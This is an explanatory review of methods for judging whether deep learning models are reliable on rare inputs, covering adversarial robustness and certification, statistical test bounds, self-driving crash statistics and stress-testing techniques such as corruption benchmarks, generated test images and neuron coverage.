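# Adversarial training, stress testing and certificates: how far they establish that deep learning models are reliable on rare inputs

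## What would it take to call a model reliable on rare inputs?

A deep learning model is a program that learns its task from examples. Engineers adjust millions or billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs match the right answers on a training set, then measure its accuracy on a test set held out from training. That accuracy is an average, so a model can score very well and still fail every time on rare inputs. Research on such failures goes under several names, including robustness, reliability assessment, verification and safety validation, and its methods range from ordinary testing to mathematical proof. These failures matter most where a single one can do serious harm, as in vehicles and medical devices, or where somebody gains from causing one, as with spam and malware filters.

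Suppose a classifier reads road signs from a car's camera and names the right sign in 99% of 10,000 test photographs. If one sign in 10,000 on the road is a stop sign half covered in snow, the test set will contain about one such photograph. Reading every snow-covered stop sign as a speed limit would lower the model's accuracy by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice among 100 other errors. But a car that passes 1,000 signs a day would misread a stop sign every ten days on average, and in practice several times in one week of January. So we can't tell from the 99% accuracy whether the model reads snowy stop signs perfectly or always gets them wrong.

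A rare input (or corner case), such as a snow-covered stop sign, is legitimate or possible in use but so uncommon that training and ordinary test data contain few or no examples like it.

### Three claims that "reliable" can stand for

Write f(x) for the model's answer on input x and y for the right answer, and let wrong(x) equal 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. The weakest claim is low average error on the n examples of a test set:

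(1/n) · Σᵢ wrong(xᵢ) ≤ a small number

A buyer of the car cares more about the signs that the car will meet. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile, Op(x). Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use it to define the failure probability λ, the chance that the model errs on the next input. The claim is then:

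λ = ∫ wrong(x) · Op(x) dx ≤ a stated target

To estimate λ, they divide the input space into small cells. Each cell i has a share of use, Opᵢ, and a failure rate, λᵢ, so that λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ. If the snowy stop signs form one cell with Opᵢ = 0.0001 and λᵢ = 1, they add only 0.0001 to a total of about 0.01. A model can therefore have a low λ and still fail on every input in a rare cell. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of failure, which the formula leaves out.

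Test accuracy estimates 1 − λ only if the test set is a fair sample of the operational profile, and often it isn't. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers normally collect balanced data, because they want the model to do well on every category and may not know the profile when they train it.

The remaining claim has no probability in it. It concerns a region around one input x, and requires that no input in the region change the answer:

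f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

A single failing x′ refutes this claim, however unlikely that x′ is. The claim also doesn't require f(x) to be correct. A classifier that answers "dog" to every input satisfies it, and Zhao and colleagues use this example to show that stability supports reliability only with the added condition f(x) = y.

Researchers disagree about how much the worst case matters when there is no attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that it matters a good deal. They reason that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion trials, whereas if a powerful adversary cannot make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that no accident will. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, holds that worst-case evaluation is often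 unnecessary in benign settings. He prefers to ask what share of random changes to an input within a given region alter the model's answer, and whether that share is below an acceptable threshold.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a proof that no failure exists within ε also shows that the failure rate within ε is zero. But if a search finds a failure, the worst-case claim is false and the safety engineer still has no failure rate. Dong, Huang and colleagues make this complaint about worst-case measures in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), and add that a model will very rarely withstand all possible perturbations of all inputs.

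### Where rare failures come from

Some corner cases arise without anyone intending them. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a distinction between an edge case, where one condition is extreme (such as almost no visibility), and a corner case, where several ordinary conditions coincide, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, and "corner case" covers both here. Combinations are harder to test than single extremes because there are so many of them. Twenty conditions with five levels each give about 95 trillion combinations.

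*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an input x with label y for which P(x, y) ≈ 0 under the distribution of the training data. Such an input may show a new object in a familiar scene, such as an unfamiliar animal on the road, or familiar objects under changed conditions, such as fog. It stops being a corner case once developers add examples like it to the training data. This definition avoids some odd results of listing hard scenarios by hand. For example, one earlier list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant supervision operated only in traffic jams.

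Inputs that are rare in the training data can be more common in use. This can happen under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in use and those used for training or testing. Suppose the maker trained the sign reader on clear-weather photographs and now sells the car in a foggy region. The model has not changed, so its failure rate λᵢ on foggy signs stays the same, but the weight Opᵢ of fog increases, and this increases λ.

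An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, although a person's judgement of it would not change. Researchers had been fooling simple spam filters since at least 2004. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups independently found an effective general method in 2013, which uses the model's own gradients to find changes to an input that cause an error. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and small neural networks in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 paper that they posted online in 2017. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

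Szegedy and colleagues describe these inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Such a pocket may have almost no probability under the operational profile, but an attacker who knows where it is can choose inputs from it every time. A low λ measured on ordinary traffic therefore gives no protection against that attacker.

A remedy for one of these sources may do nothing for another. Training on more photographs of snow would help the sign reader with snow, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the adversarial pockets. Adversarial methods, in turn, usually examine only a small region around a clean photograph, and a snow-covered sign lies far outside that region because snow changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to more realistic threats, but they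 think a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail on realistic ones too. On that view, the small-change test is useful mainly for showing that a model is unreliable.

### Threat models, budgets and norms

Since nobody can defend against every possible change to an input, work on manipulation begins with a threat model, which states the changes being considered. For Carlini and colleagues, it should specify the adversary's goal (any error, or one particular error), knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an unconstrained attacker could turn the picture into a picture of something else. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows the defence completely.

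Results are also meaningful only for the threat model under which they were measured. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, because a sticker that makes a robot fail its task poses a different risk from a hidden trigger that steers it to an action the attacker chose.

For images the threat model is usually a size limit. Let δ be the change to the input, with one entry δⱼ for each colour value of each pixel. Two measures of its size dominate:

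l-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δⱼ|

l2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σⱼ δⱼ²)

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one value, and the l2 norm is its Euclidean length. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest norm that the threat model allows.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, sets the perturbation limit ε at 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The l-infinity limit lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the l2 limit, an attacker who changes all the values equally can move each by only about 2.3 steps, but one who changes a single value can shift it by half its range.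 Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so robustness under one does not establish robustness under the other. *RobustBench* relies on both limits being small enough that the true label should stay the same. The limits are conventions for comparing classifiers, and nobody derived them from what dirt or weather does to a camera image.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly: 99% for the sign reader. The figure that one would like to have next to it is the true worst-case accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model stays correct under every change within the budget:

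A(ε) = (number of test inputs with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n

Croce and colleagues note that computing A(ε) exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible in practice for large ones. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that input. A failed attack doesn't show that it is, because a better attack might have worked, so robust accuracy is only an upper bound on A(ε). *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that stronger attacks tighten this bound by causing more errors.

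Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. It is a lower limit on robustness, because an input without a proof may still be stable. Croce and colleagues observe that certified methods often underestimate robustness significantly, especially when the developers did not train the model with certification in mind.

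Suppose the tester takes 1,000 photographs of signs. The model misreads 10 of them before any alteration. Attacks make it misread another 290, and proofs show that no allowed alteration would make it misread 550 others. For the remaining 150, neither attack nor proof succeeds.

```
0%                              55%      70%              99%
|--------------------------------|========|----------------|
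                          certified      robust          clean

====  the true worst-case accuracy lies somewhere in this stretch
```

A better attack could lower the 70% and a better proof method could raise the 55%, without any change to the model. The two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same model, test inputs, norm and budget. Readers should also check how each paper defines its terms. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "robust accuracy" for the true worst-case accuracy.

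*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that certified accuracy is also a lower bound on expected accuracy beyond the test set against any adversary who stays within the budget, assuming that inputs of different classes are far enough apart. This bound is of limited help for rare inputs because expected accuracy is again an average over a distribution, and snowy stop signs still make up only one ten-thousandth of it.

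### Certificate, test result, regulatory approval

A test result shows what the model did on the inputs tried, and any conclusion about other inputs needs a further argument, usually a statistical one. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the prediction does not change within a stated region around an input, including at points nobody tried. It does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues remark that if the model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate ensures that it stays confidently wrong throughout the region. The certificate also does not cover anything outside the threat model.

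Regulatory approval is an authority's decision to accept a product. Engineers often call this "certification" too, which is confusing because the decision covers much more than a region around an input. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backup components, fail-safes and human oversight. Standards such as IEC 61508 (for electronic safety systems) and DO-178C (for aircraft software) set requirements according to how critical the system is. Dong and colleagues describe one way to connect the model to the system, in which engineers break a safety target for the whole vehicle or robot into requirements for each component, including a failure probability for the classifier. An authority might reasonably approve a car whose sign reader has no certificate if map data and an attentive driver catch its mistakes, and it might refuse a car whose sign reader has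 excellent certificates but reads snowy stop signs as speed limits.

### What each method can do about a failure

Dong and colleagues separate testing that aims to detect as many failures as possible from testing that aims to assess reliability. A stress test uses inputs or conditions chosen because they are likely to cause failure, so it may reveal 500 failures without measuring how often failures happen. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab distinguish a further task, finding the most likely failure, which requires a model of how probable different disturbances are. Rare-event estimation uses such a model to estimate the probability of failure.

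Other methods change the model or prove something about it. Adversarial training fits the model to inputs altered to make it fail, in effect minimising the worst loss that an attack can find near each training example. Formal verification tries to prove that one network is stable around one input. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change with the input. Uncertainty estimates attach a warning to a prediction, or replace the single answer with a set of possible answers. The table's entries on reducing and ruling out failures follow Brau and colleagues for adversarial training, verification, smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks.

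| Method | Finds failures | Reduces them | Estimates their rate | Rules them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Mostly common ones | No | Yes, if the tests match use | No |
| Stress testing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rare-event estimation | Often, along the way | No | Yes, given a sound model of the inputs | No |
| Adversarial attack | Yes, within the budget | No | No | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes, during training | Yes | No | No |
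| Formal verification | Some verifiers return a counterexample | No | No | Yes, within the budget |
| Randomised smoothing | No | Yes | No | Within the budget, with high probability |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | No | Yes | No | Yes, within the budget |
| Uncertainty estimates | Flag suspect inputs | No | Prediction sets only, as an average | No |

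## How many ordinary tests show that failures are rare?

The most direct way to measure the failure probability λ is to run the model on inputs drawn as they would occur in use and count the errors. When failures are rare, the count is often zero. Zero errors in 3,000 tests doesn't mean that λ is zero, but a short calculation gives the largest λ that is still plausible after that result.

### The 3/n bound

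If the tests are independent, the model passes all n of them with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence rejects every λ that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies:

(1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − λ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small λ, ln(1 − λ) is close to −λ, so the limit is:

λ ≈ 3/n

At another confidence level C, the 3 becomes −ln(1 − C), which is about 4.6 for 99%.

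A sign reader that correctly names all 3,000 randomly drawn signs has a failure probability below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method, in that a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. However, the bound covers only the overall failure rate. If one sign in 10,000 is a snowy stop sign, there is a 74% chance that the 3,000 signs include none, so a reader that gets every snowy stop sign wrong could easily pass.

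If the model fails k times, the limit is the λ at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] · λⁱ · (1 − λ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

| Failures seen | 95% limit on λ | Limit after 3,000 tests | Tests needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 630 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1 in 480 | 6,300 |

These limits hold only if the tester chose n in advance. A tester who extends the test after each failure until the limit drops below the target will pass bad models more than 5% of the time.

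Developers usually fix the failures they find, but retraining produces a different model, which the earlier tests did not cover. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures caused by it. This problem is probably worse for neural networks than for the conventional programs they discussed, because retraining changes many parameters at once, and a fix for failures in snow may cause failures in unrelated conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires the tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same version of the software.

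### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has long required fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour from critical systems. By the same calculation, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

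They also take a Bayesian approach, in which the assessor starts with a probability distribution over failure rates (the prior) and updates it on the evidence. For an assessor who starts in complete ignorance, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, far short of a billion hours.

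Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached the same conclusion at NASA and examined two possible ways around it. One is the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the record of past failures and fixes. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second and is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing. The bugs that remain cause failures less and less often, so each takes longer to find than the last and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large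 systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The other way around this problem is to test faster than real time. This works if the system rarely acts and each trial is quick. For a system that receives one input a day and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. They had little hope of this for flight control, because it cannot be slowed down. An image classifier can process photographs very quickly, but somebody has to supply realistic photographs and the right answers. Importance sampling and splitting make failures more frequent in simulation and correct for the resulting bias, which reduces the number of trials needed if the simulation is sound.

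Very reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody can know a product is this reliable until it has been in use for a very long time. Testing works well for modest targets. British nuclear guidance at the time allowed engineers to assume, at best, one failure in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, and 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar threshold, 10⁻⁴ per item, for robots that handle objects.

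### What driving data can now support

Self-driving cars are the best-documented use of deep learning where failures kill. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock took as their benchmark the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Since real cars will have some fatal crashes, they also calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, and 11 billion to detect a 20% improvement on human drivers with 80% probability. Detecting the same improvement in reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles.

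Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list thread from December 2025, objected to the fleet size, calculating that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair, but it concerns cars already on public roads, while Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before release.

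The mileage has since grown a great deal. Fortune (2016) quoted RAND as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports driving more than 4 million miles every week. On its safety data page, Waymo gives a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

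| Severity | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Death only | Not reported separately | – | – |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Kalra and Paddock needed so many miles partly because they were looking for a 20% improvement, and an 82% difference takes far fewer miles to detect. The serious injury figures imply about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three failures give a 95% upper limit of 7.8/n, or 0.029 per million miles, which is a seventh of the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction,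 with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require. In Atlanta, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes, compared with the 1.2 it would have expected from human drivers, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

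Raw counts can also make failures seem more frequent when they are becoming rarer. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

Waymo's figures also pool miles from many software releases. On a strict reading, the count should restart with each release, but Waymo replies that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power and that it judges new releases by a separate safety process. The pooled record is good evidence about the service so far, but weaker evidence about future releases, which may be better or worse.

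### How much can earlier evidence replace testing?

Engineers assessing a car already have evidence from simulations, earlier versions and design reviews, which a Bayesian assessor can put into the prior. But when the tests produce few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can fully justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Zhao, Strigini and others, calls the extra assumptions needed to fix that shape dangerous and proposes conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only what she can defend, and of all the priors that fit her statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. A typical statement, from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), is "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³".

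Suppose that the assessor wants to show a death rate of at most p per mile, and that before any driving she is confident to degree θ that the rate is no higher than some better figure ε. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that her belief allows, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a car that misses the target is most likely to survive the test. After n miles without a death, her confidence that the rate is at most p is then:

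θ · e^(−εn) / [θ · e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) · e^(−pn)]

With p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, she needs the following death-free mileage to reach 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence θ | If ε is a tenth of the human rate | If ε is half the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million | 540 million |
| 80% | 159 million | 286 million |
| 90% | 76 million | 137 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

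Without any prior, the figure was 275 million miles. A strong prior greatly reduces the driving required, and *Safety Case Templates* concludes that it could make the amount of testing feasible. But raising the prior confidence from 80% to 90% halves the mileage, and few people could say which of the two their evidence supports. At 95% the car needs no test at all, because the assessor has assumed what she set out to show. A weak prior requires more driving than the ordinary calculation, because the method assumes the worst about everything she left unspecified.

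The next question is where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last n products all met their target. If we start with no knowledge of the developer's success rate, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. That would be a useful prior, but it requires ten similar products that someone has shown to have met their targets, and for very low failure rates there may not be even one.

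Recent work tries to keep some of the evidence gathered before a change, so that the count need not restart at zero. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives reduced weight to a car's earlier failure-free miles when the car moves to a new area. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods for software updates, which assume that the update is an improvement. It also describes a staged approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation on a small scale justifies the next, larger stage. These methods are all sensible, but they require a judgement about how similar the old and new conditions are, which cannot be made from the mileage alone.

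Engineers can also get more from a limited number of tests by calculating λ from the operational profile. In the cell model of Zhao and colleagues, the engineer uses data to estimate each cell's share of use, and estimates its failure rate by testing the model on many small random alterations of an input in that cell. Inputs in a small enough cell share one right answer, so a single labelled photograph can be used for thousands of trials. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the profile, and the engineer still has to make an assumption about cells without data. Zhao and colleagues also regard extending the estimate from the classifier to the whole system as an open problem, because the engineer has to convert a safety target per mile or per hour into one per image, while allowing for backup systems and the uncertainty of every estimate.

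### Independence, and tests that match use

Every figure so far assumes independent tests, but tests of deep learning models often aren't independent. For example, 3,000 consecutive video frames from one sunny afternoon show the same few signs repeatedly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case by adding the probability q that a failure is immediately followed by another. When q is well above λ, failures come in clusters, and a run without failures is weaker evidence because the model had fewer separate occasions to fail. For rare failures, n such tests give about as much evidence as n(1 − q) independent ones. With q = 0.9, the 3,000 frames without failures count as 300 independent tests, and the upper limit on λ rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

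The tests must also resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Simulation has the same weakness because, as He and colleagues warn, a simulator samples from an estimate of the conditions of use, so its results may understate the risk however many runs it completes.

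Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 signs were foggy. The sign reader passed them all, but 30 tests are only enough to limit its failure rate in fog to about 10%. If the maker then sells the car where a fifth of all signs are foggy, the failure probability there could be as high as 2%, which is 20 times the limit that the full test seemed to establish. Waymo's record has similar gaps. Its comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271.3 million miles put practically no limit on how often its cars would fail in snow.

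## How does stress testing look for corner cases?

If one sign in 10,000 is a snowy stop sign, a tester has to draw about 30,000 signs at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Stress testing can find failures much faster than random testing because it looks for rare cases directly. Testers can alter ordinary photographs in fixed ways, generate new images, search for inputs that activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not, or train a second program to steer a simulation towards an accident.

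### Fixed sets of corruptions and shifts

The simplest method applies the same alterations to every image in an existing test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C this way in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, motion blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object. Each corruption has five strengths, which gives 75 altered copies of the validation set. The copies need no new labels, because adding fog to a photograph of a dog doesn't change the object it shows.

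*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scores a model by dividing its accuracy on the corrupted images by its clean accuracy, so a model that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Because this score is also an average, it helps to check each condition separately. A model that fails on every image in one of the 75 conditions loses at most 1.3 percentage points of mean accuracy. Other collections test larger shifts with different pictures altogether, such as art and cartoons in ImageNet-R and drawings in ImageNet-Sketch.

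Fixed test sets take few resources to run and make models easy to compare, but they contain only the hazards that somebody thought of. For example, ImageNet-C simulates snow falling across the whole image, but not snow covering half of a stop sign.

In 2020, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues used stress tests to show that models with equal test scores can perform differently on other inputs. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. All 50 reached about 76% accuracy on ordinary test images, but their scores differed far more on some ImageNet-C corruptions, such as pixelation. Classifiers of eye photographs likewise performed similarly on the usual test but diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The paper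 calls this "underspecification" because the training data and test score don't distinguish between many different models, so which one a developer gets depends on chance.

Later work suggests that the problem depends on the shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better under many shifts, and that the relation was nearly linear. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from new hospitals. Hesse and colleagues compared 326 models and found that larger training sets improved robustness to corruption but made transformers (a common type of network) less robust to adversarial attacks. A developer can therefore expect a more accurate model to cope better with most shifts, but she still has to test her own model on the shift she cares about.

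### Generated images, and whether they are fair tests

A driving simulator can produce situations that nobody has photographed. An engineer chooses parameters such as fog density and a pedestrian's path, the simulator draws what the camera would see, and a search program varies the parameters until the system being tested makes a mistake. The right answer is known in advance because the simulator placed the objects in the scene. However, the images may be unrealistic, so a failure may come from the way the simulator draws fog.

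Generative models learn to produce new images that resemble their training data. They can look more realistic than a simulator, but they don't guarantee that the image shows what the tester intended. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, searched for failures with them as follows:

1. Choose a latent vector, the list of numbers from which the generator makes an image, such that the classifier gets the image right. This is the seed.
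2. Make 25 slightly altered copies of the vector and generate an image from each.
3. Score each image x by how strongly the classifier still prefers the expected answer: fitness(x) = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class.
4. Keep the ten vectors with the lowest scores, then mix pairs of them and add random changes to refill the group.
5. Stop when a score falls below zero, which means that the classifier has changed its answer, or after 250 rounds.

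A negative score is a real failure only if the image still shows what the seed showed. To check this, the researchers recruited 364 people and had two of them look at each image. The table gives the results for diffusion models, a kind of image generator, with the larger of two step sizes. "Recognisable" means both people saw something belonging to the task, such as a digit.

| Task | Apparent failures | Recognisable | Recognisable and still the seed's class |
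|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Of 429 apparent failures, 162 (38%) survived. The true share may be somewhat higher, because images on which the two people disagreed were discarded. An older type of generator did better on handwritten digits, where 42 of its 96 apparent failures (44%) survived.

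In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had already found the same weakness in five earlier generators. People recognised 90% of one generator's house-number images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. One image that started as a 5 looked like a 1 to the assessors. A classifier that labels this image "1" is correct, but the test would count its answer as an error.

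Checking thousands of images by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic checkers, neither of which tests whether an image's label has changed. The checkers accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. They rejected most of one tool's legible digits because the background was not quite black, and accepted ImageNet images that people saw as an incoherent patchwork.

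More recent results on automatic quality scores are mixed. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports a strong correlation between one such score and people's ratings of realism. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests combinations of alterations, found that some images were recognisable and others were not, even when they had equal scores on a related measure. These results are compatible if the scores track realism on average but are unreliable for single images. In that case, a tester could not rely on them to judge whether a particular failure is real.

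In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), restricting the range of the generator's latent vectors raised the share of valid failures on handwritten digits from 44% to 80%, in a small check with two assessors. But the restriction probably also makes the images less like corner cases.

### Coverage-guided testing

Software engineers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests run, since a line that no test runs may hide a bug. *DeepXplore* (2017) carried the idea over to neural networks. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the numbers it receives, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that the tests have activated above a threshold t:

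neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers. The program takes an input from a pool of seeds, alters it and runs the model on it. It uses the inputs that increase coverage to choose what to alter next, and repeats the process until coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out. The assumption is that higher coverage makes finding errors more likely.

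The evidence that test suites with higher neuron coverage find more defects is weak. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks to also increase neuron coverage, and used them to build 2,095 test suites for eight models. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Test suites with higher coverage also tended to have less natural images.

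That study counted only successful adversarial attacks as defects, so it leaves open whether coverage predicts other errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) addresses that question more directly. For each of four image classifiers, the researchers sorted the model's mistakes into clusters of similar images and counted each cluster as one fault. They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes and checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more faults. Neuron coverage correlated significantly with faults in 2 of the 20 combinations of classifier and size. A measure of how varied the images were did better, but its correlations were only about 0.25 to 0.39.

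Early studies reported that coverage-guided tools found many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes this to the tools' attack-like search rather than the coverage they reached. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage need not match the number of failures found, because a test set made up entirely of edge cases can find many failures while covering little else. This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a measure of breadth, but it gives up the link to finding failures that made coverage attractive. They also show that one leading criterion changes by up to 10.42% when the same tests are run in a different order. They mention one criterion that correlates strongly with fault detection, and it measures combinations of features in the inputs. Together with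 the result on varied images, this suggests that testers should care more about the variety of their images than about which neurons respond.

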